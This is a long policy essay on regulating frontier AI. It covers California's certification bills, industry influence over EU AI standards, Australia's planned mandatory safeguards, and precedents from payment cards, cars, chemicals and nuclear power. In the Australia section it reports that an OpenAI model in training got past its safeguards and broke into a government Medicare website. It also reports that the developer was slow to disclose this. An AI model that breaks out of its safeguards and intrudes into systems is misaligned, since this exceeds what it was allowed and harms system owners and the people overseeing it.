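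California legislators put forward two related bills in 2025. Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813, in its original form, would have let the state's attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models. Hadfield's co-author Andrew Freedman heads Fathom, which backed the bill. Certification would have been voluntary, but the developer of a certified model would have had a legal defence if someone sued over injury or property damage the model caused. The attorney general could have withdrawn an organisation's approval, which would have given the public some control over who counts as an evaluator. But developers would still have chosen among the approved organisations and presumably paid them. The legal defence would have made a lenient certificate more valuable to developers and made it harder for anyone the model injured to win in court.

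Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405 was more modest. It would have required certain AI auditors to enrol with a state agency, given the public a way to report misconduct, and restricted auditors from taking jobs with companies they had just audited. A public register is useful, but this one would have been as open to Accenture as to METR. The limit on jobs matters because an auditor who hopes to work for a developer next year has a reason to be lenient now. Developers would still have chosen and paid their own auditors, and auditors would have had no power to stop a release.

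The licensed verifiers in the FRONTIER Act would have to decide whether a developer's framework limits catastrophic risk enough. That is a much better question than whether controls work "as intended", since a framework can work as intended and still be too weak. A licence would also keep out some unqualified or heavily conflicted firms if its conditions covered their other business with the developer, as the researchers' letter recommends. But a licence only determines who may be a verifier, so Congress would still have to settle who picks one for each developer, who pays, and whether a verifier may publish a finding that the developer wants to keep secret.

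Congress could follow Gujarat's example. A public agency would assign each developer a verifier from the licensed list and pay the verifier from a fund that all developers support in proportion to their revenue. At a rate of 0.05%, a developer with $40 billion in annual revenue would pay $20 million a year, and one with $100 million would pay $50,000. The law would guarantee verifiers access to developers' records and staff, and only a public official could order a verifier to withhold a finding.

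Random assignment would be less practical for AI than for pollution, because few organisations can test a frontier model and some may be good at biology but not at hacking. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed embedded evaluators in September but warned that a handful of organisations should not control oversight, and a short list of licensed verifiers could give a few organisations that control. The agency would probably have to match verifiers to models by skill and move each verifier to a different developer every few years. A developer should be able to object to a verifier, for example because it also works for a competitor, but should have to give its reasons in public.

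## Company influence on public standards: Europe's AI committee and Australia's plan

Even when a public agency assigns verifiers to AI developers, someone has to write the standard the verifiers apply. The European Union has a binding AI law and regulators who can enforce it, but it left much of the law's technical detail to a private committee on which AI companies have seats.

### How a European standard gains legal force

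The EU's AI Act sets duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess borrowers. Developers must, for example, manage a system's risks and train it on suitable data, but the act does not say how much risk is acceptable or how representative the data must be. EU product law has worked this way since 1985, with legislators setting the essential requirements and standards bodies supplying the details.

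The European Commission, the EU's executive, asked two private standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the AI standards. Their joint committee, JTC 21, drafts them. Anyone may comment on a finished draft, and the national standards bodies then vote on it. If the Commission approves the result, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. The Commission explained in February 2026 that a company that follows a cited standard gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning authorities presume it obeys the parts of the law that the standard covers.

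Suppose a standard requires the maker of a hiring system to compare its training data with the working population in five ways. A company that makes the five comparisons is presumed to obey the law, even if its system still rejects qualified women too often. Companies may ignore the standard and prove that they obey the law another way, but that is slower and riskier, so most will probably follow it.

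### Who sits on the committee

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that tracks corporate lobbying, tried to compile one, mostly by searching LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee. The group identified 143 people (*Bias baked in*, 2025).

| Background | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
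| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

The group concluded that 55% of the people it found worked for companies or consultancies. *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report* (Kroet, 2025) presented this as a share of the committee's members, but the group's list was incomplete. The Commission put the number of experts at more than 200. If there were exactly 200, the list missed 57 of them, and the share could be anywhere from 39%, if none of the 57 worked for a company or consultancy, to 68%, if all of them did.

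Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to think that some kinds of members were more likely than others to mention the committee, JTC 21, online. That seems too confident, because a consultant who sells advice on the AI Act has an obvious reason to advertise a seat on it that a civil servant lacks.

In January 2025 the European Commission told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry was still in the majority on the committee, and that this was natural for such technical work. But a year later it cited a survey of the committee in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts. The Commission did not report how many members had answered, and the results are on a platform that the public can't open. The survey may not conflict with Corporate Europe Observatory's count. Some self-employed consultants may have called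 themselves independent in the survey, while Corporate Europe Observatory counted them as industry.

Headcounts are also a poor measure of influence. Only about 13 of the 143 people worked for American companies, which is weak support for the claim in the report's subtitle, "How Big Tech sets its own AI standards". The group's interviews with more than ten people involved in the work are better evidence. One unnamed expert had heard people from seven countries voice very similar opinions, then realised they all had the same line manager. An officer on one national AI committee said about 20 people followed the work there and at most five wrote anything.

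A company with offices in several countries can join several national bodies, and those bodies cast the votes. Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations. A delegation's leader has to present the position the national body agreed on, but can influence how that body reaches it. Two of the 89 members of Britain's AI committee came from civil society.

### The dispute over ISO 42001

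Kris Shrishak, who took part in European standard-setting for the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, told the campaign group that drafting often begins with an empty page and a call for contributions. A company that already has an internal policy can submit it, and everyone else then works from that text.

In 2023 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and a sister body published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard on how organisations should manage AI. Large American technology companies pushed hard for Europe to adopt it as the AI Act's standard for quality management, according to an expert who sat on both the international committee and JTC 21. A Microsoft employee had edited the international text and was also JTC 21's editor for the subject.

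In the AI Act, "risk" means risk to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, whereas in ISO 42001 it means risk to the organisation. Under ISO's definition, a company could have weighed harm to someone's rights against its own lost profit. Other members of JTC 21 objected, and the committee agreed to go through the ISO text line by line and depart from it where necessary. The European Commission ruled that ISO 42001 was unsuitable for this part of the act.

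In the best-documented case of companies trying to steer an AI standard in Europe, the companies did not get what they wanted, because committee members noticed the problem and the Commission, a public body above the committee, could refuse the text. The Standards Authority for Frontier AI, as the three developers had planned it by September, would have had no public body above it with that power.

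The dispute held up work on quality management by more than a year. Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected that large companies wanted the delay, but the members who objected to ISO 42001 also prolonged the work, with good reason. The Commission had cited no standard for the AI Act by February 2026, and most high-risk duties were due to apply that August. The EU then postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review. The slow work on standards therefore benefited any company that preferred to have no rules yet, whether or not it had tried to cause the delay.

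### The code of practice for general-purpose models

JTC 21's standards apply to high-risk systems, not to frontier models as such. Frontier models come under the EU's voluntary code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act.

Independent chairs, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake, led the drafting. The Commission received 430 submissions, and almost 1,000 organisations and individuals expressed interest in taking part. But model developers also had workshops with the chairs and vice-chairs that other participants did not attend. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* says that the largest companies had fought "tooth and nail" against rules for the most advanced models.

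Separate workshops are defensible, since a developer won't describe a weakness in its safeguards in front of hundreds of strangers. But developers could also use them to argue that a requirement costs too much, and nobody who disagreed would be there to answer. The chairs could have dealt with this by publishing a summary of what each company asked for, without the security details.

The developers did not get everything they wanted. Meta refused to sign the finished code in July 2025, saying it went beyond the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Their signatures could mean that the chairs wrote a sensible code, or that the workshops had made it easy for the companies to accept.

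### What research on influence can establish

In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues studied how companies influence AI policy in the United States. They held 17 interviews with policy experts in January and February 2024, excluding anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. They showed each expert a table of possible channels of influence and asked which mattered most.

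Experts named agenda-setting in 15 of the 17 interviews. Agenda-setting means influencing which problems officials discuss and which solutions seem reasonable to them. Direct advocacy came up in 13 interviews and influence through academic research in 10. Some experts gave companies' voluntary safety policies as an example of agenda-setting, because an official who needs a rule may start from the one that companies already follow. Officials could also use the White House accord as a starting point.

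Most of the experts feared that companies would bring about weak rules or none. Only three interviews touched on companies using rules against competitors, and one expert doubted that this was a goal yet, because AI developers had not managed to make money from their products. The developers' revenue has since made that reasoning out of date. Another expert predicted that large companies might get their existing practices written into law and force competitors to match them, which is closer to the current worry.

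The study was small and did not use a random sample of experts. It also warns against concluding that companies had already captured American AI policy, which most of the experts did not believe.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, looked for signs of influence in the news instead. They listed 27 mechanisms, including lobbying, private meetings and standard-setting by groups of companies, and found 249 instances of them in 100 articles. They took 25 of the articles at random from a collection that researchers had built up while discussing the subject. The other 75 were Reuters reports from around the time of three AI summits and the final negotiations over the AI Act.

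The results depended heavily on how the researchers chose the articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles they collected themselves but only 3% of the Reuters ones. Neither figure measures how common lobbying is, because the researchers deliberately collected articles about influence, and reporters seldom hear about private meetings.

The labels also required a lot of judgement. Two people read each of the 100 articles separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35. They then discussed each disagreement and settled on a final set. Some of the mechanisms are very broad. "Hyping technologies" and disregarding existing laws both count, so a report about a copyright dispute can add to the total even if nobody tried to change a rule. Birhane and colleagues state they did not set out to measure the extent of capture.

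Both studies are useful as lists of what to watch for, but they can't show that a particular rule would have been different without the companies. For example, Birhane and colleagues write that the EU's code of practice became weaker with each draft, until protections for human rights were optional. Company pressure could explain that, but a chair could also have decided that the AI Act gave no basis for making those protections compulsory.

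To tell such explanations apart, a researcher would need the text from before and after each company commented on it, and preferably a similar text that no company had commented on. The economists who studied bond ratings had such a comparison. Outsiders cannot make one for Europe's AI standards because JTC 21 keeps its working drafts and minutes confidential.

### Australia's plan

In June 2026 an OpenAI model in training got past its safeguards and broke into an Australian government website that provides statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not tell the government until September, when it sent a message to a general inbox that staff check once a day. Mayger's *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies* (2026) reports that the model did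 not obtain sensitive personal data. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the direct consequences were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

On 10 November his government announced that it would legislate for mandatory protections. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) sets out six duties for companies that want to offer frontier AI in Australia:

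- keep security controls in place throughout development and deployment;
- identify and manage serious risks from their models;
- allow independent evaluation of the models;
- notify the government of incidents rapidly;
- maintain and publish a safety and security framework;
- respond to updated standards and rules as the technology changes.

A new regulator would enforce these duties with "significant penalties". The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had ordered into the Medicare incident. Two of these were to consider a deadline for reporting models that misbehave or carry out cyberattacks, and to consider making it a crime for a company to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by its model. The government has not released the full review, and Albanese suggested national security was the reason, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown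 after OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

The duty to report incidents addresses a real gap, since OpenAI took about three months to send an email. Much of the rest depends on details the government has not settled, and there is no draft law, starting date or threshold for which models count as frontier AI. "Rapidly" could mean a day or a month. If the duty to keep security controls in place during deployment requires developers to be able to withdraw their models, no open-weight developer could comply.

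The government also has not said who will write the updated standards. Under the plan, the Australian AI Safety Institute, a government body, would provide technical expertise as global standards evolve. Borrowing international standards saves a small country a lot of work, and Europe does it too. In 2023, about 35% of CEN's standards were copied directly from ISO's. But a vice-president of the Chinese technology company Huawei chairs the international committee on AI, and people who have worked on the committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that large technology companies dominate it. If Australia adopts that committee's standards unchanged, it will accept whatever influence the companies had over them, without reviewing them as Europe reviewed ISO 42001.

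Large companies can also pressure the government of a small market by threatening to leave. In February 2021 Facebook blocked news for Australian users for about a week while Parliament considered a law to make it pay publishers, and restored it after the government agreed to amendments. OpenAI also has influence through its involvement in building a very large data centre near Sydney. A company that dislikes the draft law will therefore have more to bargain with than its knowledge of AI, though Australia will not necessarily give way.

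Illinois's SB 315 concerns audits, in which an auditor usually checks a company's conduct against a written standard or the company's own plan. Australia's institute would instead assess the models themselves. Audits cost the government much less, because a state can order them without employing anyone who knows how to test a frontier model. But their value depends on who wrote the standard and who picks the auditor. Under Australia's scheme, the developer would not choose who assesses its model.

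### Can governments manage without the companies' experts?

The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked about the institute's new job: "Where are those people in the plan?" Governments elsewhere have this problem too. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that regulators find it hard not to defer to companies that know far more than they do. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that lawmakers' hurry to protect the public from AI may instead lead to regulatory capture, because the industry changes quickly and a few companies hold most of the resources and information.

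This is a good reason not to assume that a public regulator will be independent, but it doesn't support letting companies set the rules themselves. A body run by developers is at greater risk of industry influence than a regulator that hears mostly from them.

Governments also need fewer experts to check a standard than to write one. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all of JTC 21's drafts for the AI Act. The European Commission says they found problems with the drafts' scope and level of technical detail, and with how they fitted together. The Commission had previously hired the consulting firm EY to assess standards on other subjects. EY works for technology companies and has people on JTC 21, so using the Commission's own staff also removed a conflict of interest. A dozen officials could not have written all those standards, and they still had to rely on industry for much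 of the first draft.

Technical staff don't solve everything. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies like to fight over technical details, where they have the most data and officials are likely to lose. Officials who can follow the details also have to notice when those details are beside the point, such as when a company offers five ways to measure bias but nobody has asked how much bias is acceptable.

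### Remedies for unequal participation

#### Paying for public-interest seats

The EU already pays four organisations a total of about €4.2 million a year to represent small businesses, consumers, workers and the environment in standard-setting. That money has to cover every subject from toys to AI. It has given them some influence over AI standards. The small-business organisation leads the working group that handles risk management and quality management, and the consumer organisation has experts in every working group. Trade unions lead a group on widening participation, which produces ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) for people who can't follow the committee full time.

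These organisations cannot vote on the standards, though, because only the national bodies can. More money for seats in Brussels would therefore not help on the national committees, where companies have the greatest advantage. If a full-time expert costs €150,000 a year including travel, the EU could place one on each of 20 national committees for €3 million a year. It should award the money for several years at a time, so that experts don't lose their jobs for opposing a committee's larger members.

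#### Disclosing employers and clients

The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) calls transparency a key principle of standard-setting, but the committee's code of conduct generally bars participants from identifying one another when repeating what they heard in a meeting. Even the committee's own platform lists each expert only under the national body that appointed them.

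Corporate Europe Observatory asked for JTC 21 to follow the rules for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission refused because this would exclude every company that makes AI, and the committee would lose their expertise. That is a fair objection to banning conflicts of interest, but not to disclosing them. JTC 21 could publish each member's employer, and each consultant's clients, while keeping individual remarks private. The chair would then know if seven supporters of a proposal all worked for one company, and could count them as one voice when judging whether there was consensus.

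The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints against EU institutions, is looking into this. In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she told the Commission that important issues remained and asked whether it had the legal means to demand more openness. Her inquiry was still open in October.

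#### A second route to a standard

The University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* quotes experts who want a "twin track", in which the Commission could also issue its own specifications after a more open public process. The AI Act already allows the Commission to write such specifications. In February 2026 the Commission had no plans to do so, but said it would reconsider if JTC 21's standards proved inadequate.

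A believable threat to use that power would help even if the Commission never carried it out. A company that gains from delay has little reason to compromise while only the committee can produce a standard. Such a company would have more reason to compromise if the Commission set a date after which it would write the standard itself.

#### Public testing capacity

A regulator that can run its own tests is harder to mislead about what a model does. Australia would need to hire testers before the law takes effect and give them a legal right to see unreleased models and incident records. It will have trouble matching the salaries AI developers pay, but it could share testers with Britain and other governments that have similar institutes, though each would want to examine its own security-sensitive cases.

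The Australian government will probably hire some testers from the companies whose models they will test, and some will probably return to those companies later. A ban on all such moves would shrink an already short supply of experts. It would do less damage to bar testers from assessing a former employer, and from joining a company for a year after testing its models. Australia could write both limits into the law it is now drafting, before it has any testers who would object.

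## Earlier industries that wrote their own safety and security rules

Governments deciding how far to trust AI developers can look at what happened when other industries wrote their own rules. Card networks decide whether a shop's computers are secure, and European carmakers long controlled who could sell and service their cars. American chemical companies adopted a safety code after a disaster, and nuclear power companies inspect one another's plants. Only the nuclear scheme has a strong reputation, and nuclear companies had advantages that AI developers mostly lack.

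### Payment cards

In 2006 Visa, MasterCard, American Express, Discover and the Japanese network JCB founded the Payment Card Industry Security Standards Council. The council writes the security standard for businesses that handle card data. The standard's 12 requirements include encrypting card numbers and limiting which employees can see them. In 2016, when retailers complained about the council, only the five founders had seats on its executive committee, according to Finextra's *Retailers flag PCI anti-trust concerns with FTC*.

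The card networks enforce the standard through the banks that process shops' payments. A shop or bank that ignores it can lose access to the networks, as ATM Marketplace's *Retailers to FTC* (2016) explains. The networks can also charge the bank, which usually passes the bill on to the shop. After hackers stole card data from the shoe retailer Genesco in 2010, Visa collected about $13 million from Genesco's banks, which took the money from Genesco. Genesco sued Visa, saying it had not broken the standard.

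On 23 May 2016 the National Retail Federation, which represents American shops, asked the FTC to investigate the council. The federation's lawyer, Mallory Duncan, wrote that the council met none of the federal government's principles for voluntary standards bodies, Fortune (2016) reported. Those principles include balancing different interests and hearing appeals. The federation also said the standard was "not voluntary", since few shops can refuse cards, according to Out-Law News' *US retailers challenge how payment card data security standards are set*. The federation wanted the FTC to stop treating the standard as a benchmark and to work with bodies such as ANSI instead.

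Stephen Orfei, general manager of the PCI Security Standards Council, told The Green Sheet that the complaint was unfounded. In a 2009 letter, the council had pointed out to merchant groups that they could already give feedback on its standards. But merchants who can give feedback without a vote still depend on the card networks' goodwill.

Card networks benefit when shops pay to protect a payment system that the networks designed. They don't compete with a shoe retailer like Genesco, so they gain nothing by driving it out of business. The federation complained that the networks had also imposed the switch to chip cards without consulting merchants. An AI developer could shift costs in the same way, for example by making its customers watch for misuse that a better-designed model would have refused to help with.

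The payment card security standard is probably the closest precedent for a developer that sells only to customers it considers secure. Project Glasswing's new members had to meet security requirements that Anthropic did not list, whereas a shop can read the card standard to see what it must do.

#### Checking the checkers

Large merchants generally prove their compliance by paying an assessor from the council's approved list, while most small ones fill in a self-assessment questionnaire. In March 2016, the FTC ordered nine assessment companies to explain how they measured retailers' compliance, according to Retail Dive. It also asked what other services they sold to the businesses they assessed. The quality of these assessments mattered to the FTC because three months earlier it had settled a case against the Wyndham hotel group on terms that relied on them. The FTC does not appear to have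 published its findings or brought a case against the council.

A company can pass a security assessment without being secure. Target, an American retail chain, passed one in September 2013, and about two months later hackers began stealing the details of 40 million payment cards from it.

In 2015 Verizon, one of the nine assessment companies, said that none of the breached businesses it had investigated over ten years had fully complied with the standard at the time of the breach. This isn't strong support for the standard, because an investigator who arrives after a breach is looking for a fault and, with so many detailed checks to go through, will probably find one. Comparing how often hackers get into businesses that passed and similar businesses that failed would be more informative. A certificate for AI developers would need the same comparison, which is hard to make with so few developers.

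### Cars

In his September essay for Cohere, Aidan Gomez used the car industry as a warning. He wrote that European carmakers lobbied for a broad antitrust waiver in 1985, arguing that cars were complex and safety-critical, so their makers had to control who was qualified to sell and service them.

In 1974 the European Commission approved BMW's agreements with its dealers and hoped that other carmakers would copy the terms. Many kept submitting their own agreements instead, according to the Commission's *Report on the evaluation of Regulation (EC) No 1475/95* (2000). The Commission eventually solved this problem by writing one exemption for the whole industry, which applied from July 1985.

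The exemption let a carmaker choose its dealers, limit their number and give each a territory. The carmaker could set standards for their premises, equipment and training, and could generally stop them from selling other brands or supplying cars to resellers outside the network. It could also require dealers to repair cars.

The Commission accepted the carmakers' argument that cars need expert maintenance and that a maker could not train and inform an unlimited number of repairers. But its own report in 2000 showed that makers of motorcycles, computers and medical equipment used less restrictive ways of selling their products, even though medical equipment is highly complex and can do enormous harm when it fails. This made the argument look weak, because if the restrictions were necessary for safety, makers of other dangerous products should have needed them too.

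#### What happened to independent repairers

Under the 1985 rules, independent repairers could buy a carmaker's spare parts from its dealers. They also needed technical information to fix the cars, but the exemption didn't oblige carmakers to provide it until 1995. Even then, a carmaker could refuse if the information was covered by intellectual property rights or was substantial secret know-how.

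Pressure for a more open market grew. In April 2000, Britain's Competition Commission concluded that the exemption allowed practices that harmed the public. The European Parliament (2002) insisted that more competition must not endanger road safety, but said that keeping the existing system would also be harmful.

A reform that year let authorised repairers use other brands of spare parts. It also gave dealers more secure contracts so that they could compete in ways their carmaker disliked, according to the European Commission's *Technical Annex 1*. In 2010 the Commission dropped the special rules for selling new cars but kept some that protect competition in spare parts.

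Independent repairers survived all this. The European Commission (2009) estimated that authorised repairers did about 45% to 60% of car repairs, depending on the country. Independent repairers now earn roughly half of the industry's repair revenue, according to the European Commission's *Evaluation of Commission Regulation (EU) No 461/2010* (2026). The Commission couldn't work out how much its rules had affected that share, because the industry has had special rules since 1985 and too much else has changed since then for a useful comparison with earlier years.

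The argument over safety has since moved to software. Modern cars often have a secure gateway, which blocks access to the car's internal network until the repairer proves who they are. Gateways can keep out hackers, but also garages that compete with the maker's authorised repairers. In a survey for the Commission, 93% of authorised workshops said they could both read and write vehicle data, compared with 48% of independent repairers. Some of that gap may be due to how much each had invested in equipment, but 67% of carmakers said they applied different access policies to independents.

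In 2023 the European Commission added guidance that carmakers must not use cybersecurity as an excuse to withhold data, and that any restriction must be proportionate. The same year, the EU's highest court ruled against the carmaker FCA, holding that carmakers could not add their own conditions to the access that EU law guarantees. An AI law could apply a similar rule to developers that refuse security firms access to their models.

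Gomez's example is less useful against the waiver that Amodei requested, because he wants competing developers to be able to coordinate, which the car rules never allowed. The car exemption covered agreements between a carmaker and its own dealers. Under the 1995 version, an agreement between two carmakers automatically lost its protection.

### Chemicals

In December 1984, gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. Americans blamed the whole chemical industry, and the share with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. According to the researcher Jennifer Nash, trade associations tend to adopt codes of this kind in industries that people consider unsafe or untrustworthy. That makes the AI industry an obvious candidate for such a code.

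The Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose roughly 180 members produced most of the industry's output, launched the Responsible Care programme in October 1989 and required every member to adopt it. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. For example, a company had to keep reducing its waste, but it could do that by using less paper in its offices.

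Each member assessed itself once a year and sent the association the results, signed by its chief executive. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it expelled none in the programme's first decade. One board member called this a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law partly explains the lack of expulsions, because it limits how far competitors can punish each other for breaking a joint agreement.

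#### Did members improve faster?

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, the business professors Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared members of the programme with non-members, using pollution reports that federal law had required from factories since 1987. Their sample covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. Of those companies, 130 belonged to the programme in 1990 and 160 by 1996.

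The researchers weighted 246 chemicals by danger, using the smallest spill of each that a company had to report to the government. That threshold was one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated what a plant of a given size and type would normally emit, and scored each plant by how far it was above or below that figure. Without this step, a large company would have looked dirty because it made a lot of chemicals.

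Companies that polluted more than expected for their size and type were more likely to be members. In the main comparison, members then improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers controlled for fixed differences between companies, but that test relied only on the few companies that joined or left after 1990. Members may also have reported their early emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier at the start. The study is therefore good evidence that the programme did not speed up improvement, but much weaker evidence that it slowed improvement down.

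The industry's total emissions, weighted by danger, fell by almost half over the period. If the association had reported only its own members' progress, it could have called the programme a success. Members could be compared with non-members because the government had required both groups to publish the same data. Outsiders have no comparable data on AI developers, so if a standards body announced fewer incidents among its members, nobody could tell whether its rules were the reason.

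*The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) discusses why such programmes can fail. Poor performers may join to look respectable, members may neglect work that nobody checks, and companies can benefit from the industry's better reputation without helping to earn it. *Policing Pollution* (Cunningham, 1994), a study written for Australia's Criminology Research Council, had also found collective action problems in the programme.

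#### Accidents and certification

Later research is more favourable to the programme on accidents. In two 2013 papers, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger studied American chemical plants from 1988 to 2001. They estimated that membership cut a plant's accidents by about 69%, but raised its air pollution, weighted for danger, by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme.

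These results could be consistent, because members had more reason to help each other prevent explosions than to cut emissions. An explosion makes the news and damages every chemical company's reputation, whereas slightly higher emissions usually don't. If AI developers behave the same way, a joint body might be fairly good at preventing models from breaking into other companies' systems. It would probably do less to prevent harms that rarely make headlines, such as a hiring system that slightly favours men.

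By 2002 the association had replaced the codes with a new management system and introduced a compulsory security programme with third-party verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). Chemical Processing, a trade magazine, called the programme's development "remarkable". King's article for the Tuck School of Business, *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, cites a federal report that credits his and Lenox's research with helping the programme achieve its promise. Neither article shows that certified plants became cleaner or safer. The 2013 papers can't show whether they did, because their data stop in 2001.

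### Nuclear power

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) recounts that President Carter's commission on the accident recommended that the industry set up a body to improve its own safety. Nuclear plant operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that year, and every American utility with a nuclear plant now belongs to it.

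INPO sends teams of experienced nuclear staff, including people from other utilities, to watch a plant at work and review how its managers run it. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) quotes Ho Nieh, who chairs the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), as saying that INPO's process is "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". INPO grades each plant and shares the grades privately with the industry's chief executives, so the executive responsible for a badly run plant has to face peers who know about it.

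#### Why members listen

Nuclear utilities fear each other's accidents. According to the NRC, the industry recognizes that one utility's actions affect all the others. Germany's decision to give up nuclear power after the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan suggests the utilities are right to worry.

Nuclear operators also share the cost of accidents. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if an accident anywhere in the country costs more than the plant's own insurance covers, every operator can owe more than $150 million for each reactor it owns. This gives operators a much stronger reason to support INPO now than in 1979, when the maximum charge was only $5 million per reactor. The blogger Jack Devanney, who calls the arrangement a "suicide pact," thinks it explains why the industry founded INPO that year, but he probably overstates its role. Insurers also use INPO's work when they decide whether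 to cover a plant and how much to charge, and Devanney says the operator of a plant outside INPO would find it almost impossible to buy insurance.

INPO also has a regulator behind it, the NRC, which can close a plant. King and Lenox write that INPO has twice given the NRC its own assessment of a plant, and that one of these cases ended in a shutdown order. They cite the scholar Joseph Rees, who called the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet".

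The NRC and INPO can reinforce each other. In 1987 the NRC shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania because control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then criticised the plant owner's management in a letter to the company's board, and the company's two top executives soon left. The NRC could keep the reactors closed, but a government agency would have had much more difficulty telling a private company to replace its leaders.

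#### How well it works

The United States has had no accident on the scale of Three Mile Island since INPO began. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology modelled INPO's effect in 1998 and found that its work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full power. INPO says even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million, so a utility can often make money by following INPO's advice.

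We can't tell how much of the improvement INPO caused. All the utilities joined, so researchers can't compare members with non-members, as King and Lenox did for the chemical industry. The NRC also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island. And INPO can miss serious problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin steel lining. Neither INPO nor the NRC had caught it in time.

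The public mostly has to take INPO's word for what it finds. At the request of members of Congress, the congressional watchdog reviewed how the NRC used INPO's evaluations (GAO, 1991). The next year, a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC could keep its copies of INPO's reports secret. Secrecy may encourage engineers to speak frankly, but it also prevents people who live near a plant from learning what the inspectors think of it.

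The NRC has come to depend on INPO. It has handed INPO some of its responsibility for training programmes, and the two jointly prepared the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026). Nieh has justified plans for fewer federal inspections partly on the grounds that the industry has a strong safety culture.

New companies may not share that culture. Of nine start-ups in a federal programme for advanced reactors, only one had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers by April 2026, though some of the others said they might. An adviser to Aalo Atomics, one of the nine, said it was too early to commit fully, partly because INPO developed its methods for larger reactors. If newcomers stay out of INPO and the NRC cuts inspections because INPO is so thorough, the least experienced operators could get the least supervision.

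### What made the difference

King thinks effective programmes need outside pressure, impartial checks and a way to revise their rules. The four cases suggest it also matters whether members suffer from each other's failures and whether the people who write the rules compete with those they judge.

| | Payment cards | Cars | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the rules | Five card networks | Carmakers, within limits the European Commission set | The chemical trade association | Nuclear utilities |
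| Who enforced them | The networks, through banks | Carmakers, through dealer contracts | Members assessed themselves | INPO, with help from insurers and the NRC |
| Who was left out | Shops had no vote | Independent dealers and repairers | Outside inspectors | The public, which can't read most reports |
| What they measured | Compliance with 12 requirements | Dealers' premises, equipment and training | Management practices | How plants are run, including unplanned shutdowns |
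| Public authority in reserve | The FTC, which did not supervise the council | The Commission, which could withdraw the exemption | Pollution regulators, who did not enforce the codes | The NRC, which can close a plant |
| Penalties | Charges and loss of card payments | Loss of the dealership | Expulsion, never used | Pressure from peers, insurance costs and referral to the NRC |
| Shared exposure to one member's accident | Some, through trust in cards | Little | Reputation | Reputation and accident bills |
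| Authors compete with those they judge | No, but they bargain over costs | Yes, through their dealers | Often | Very little |

INPO differs from the other systems mainly because it combines a strong regulator, real penalties, shared exposure and little competition between members. The card networks' power to ruin a shop makes shops obey, but it doesn't make the standard fair or show that it works. A public authority isn't enough by itself either, since the European Commission could have withdrawn the car exemption at any time, yet carmakers kept most of their control for 17 years.

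Four cases are too few to prove that all of these conditions are necessary, and writers tend to choose examples that fit their argument. But the conditions make sense for reasons that don't depend on the nuclear industry. A company is more likely to report a competitor honestly if it would suffer from the competitor's accident and wouldn't profit from seeing the competitor punished.

### Which conditions AI developers meet

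AI developers partly share each other's risks. After OpenAI's model broke into the Medicare website, Australia announced duties for every company that wants to offer frontier AI there. The leading developers, like the nuclear utilities, are few enough for their chief executives to know one another, so embarrassment might influence them somewhat.

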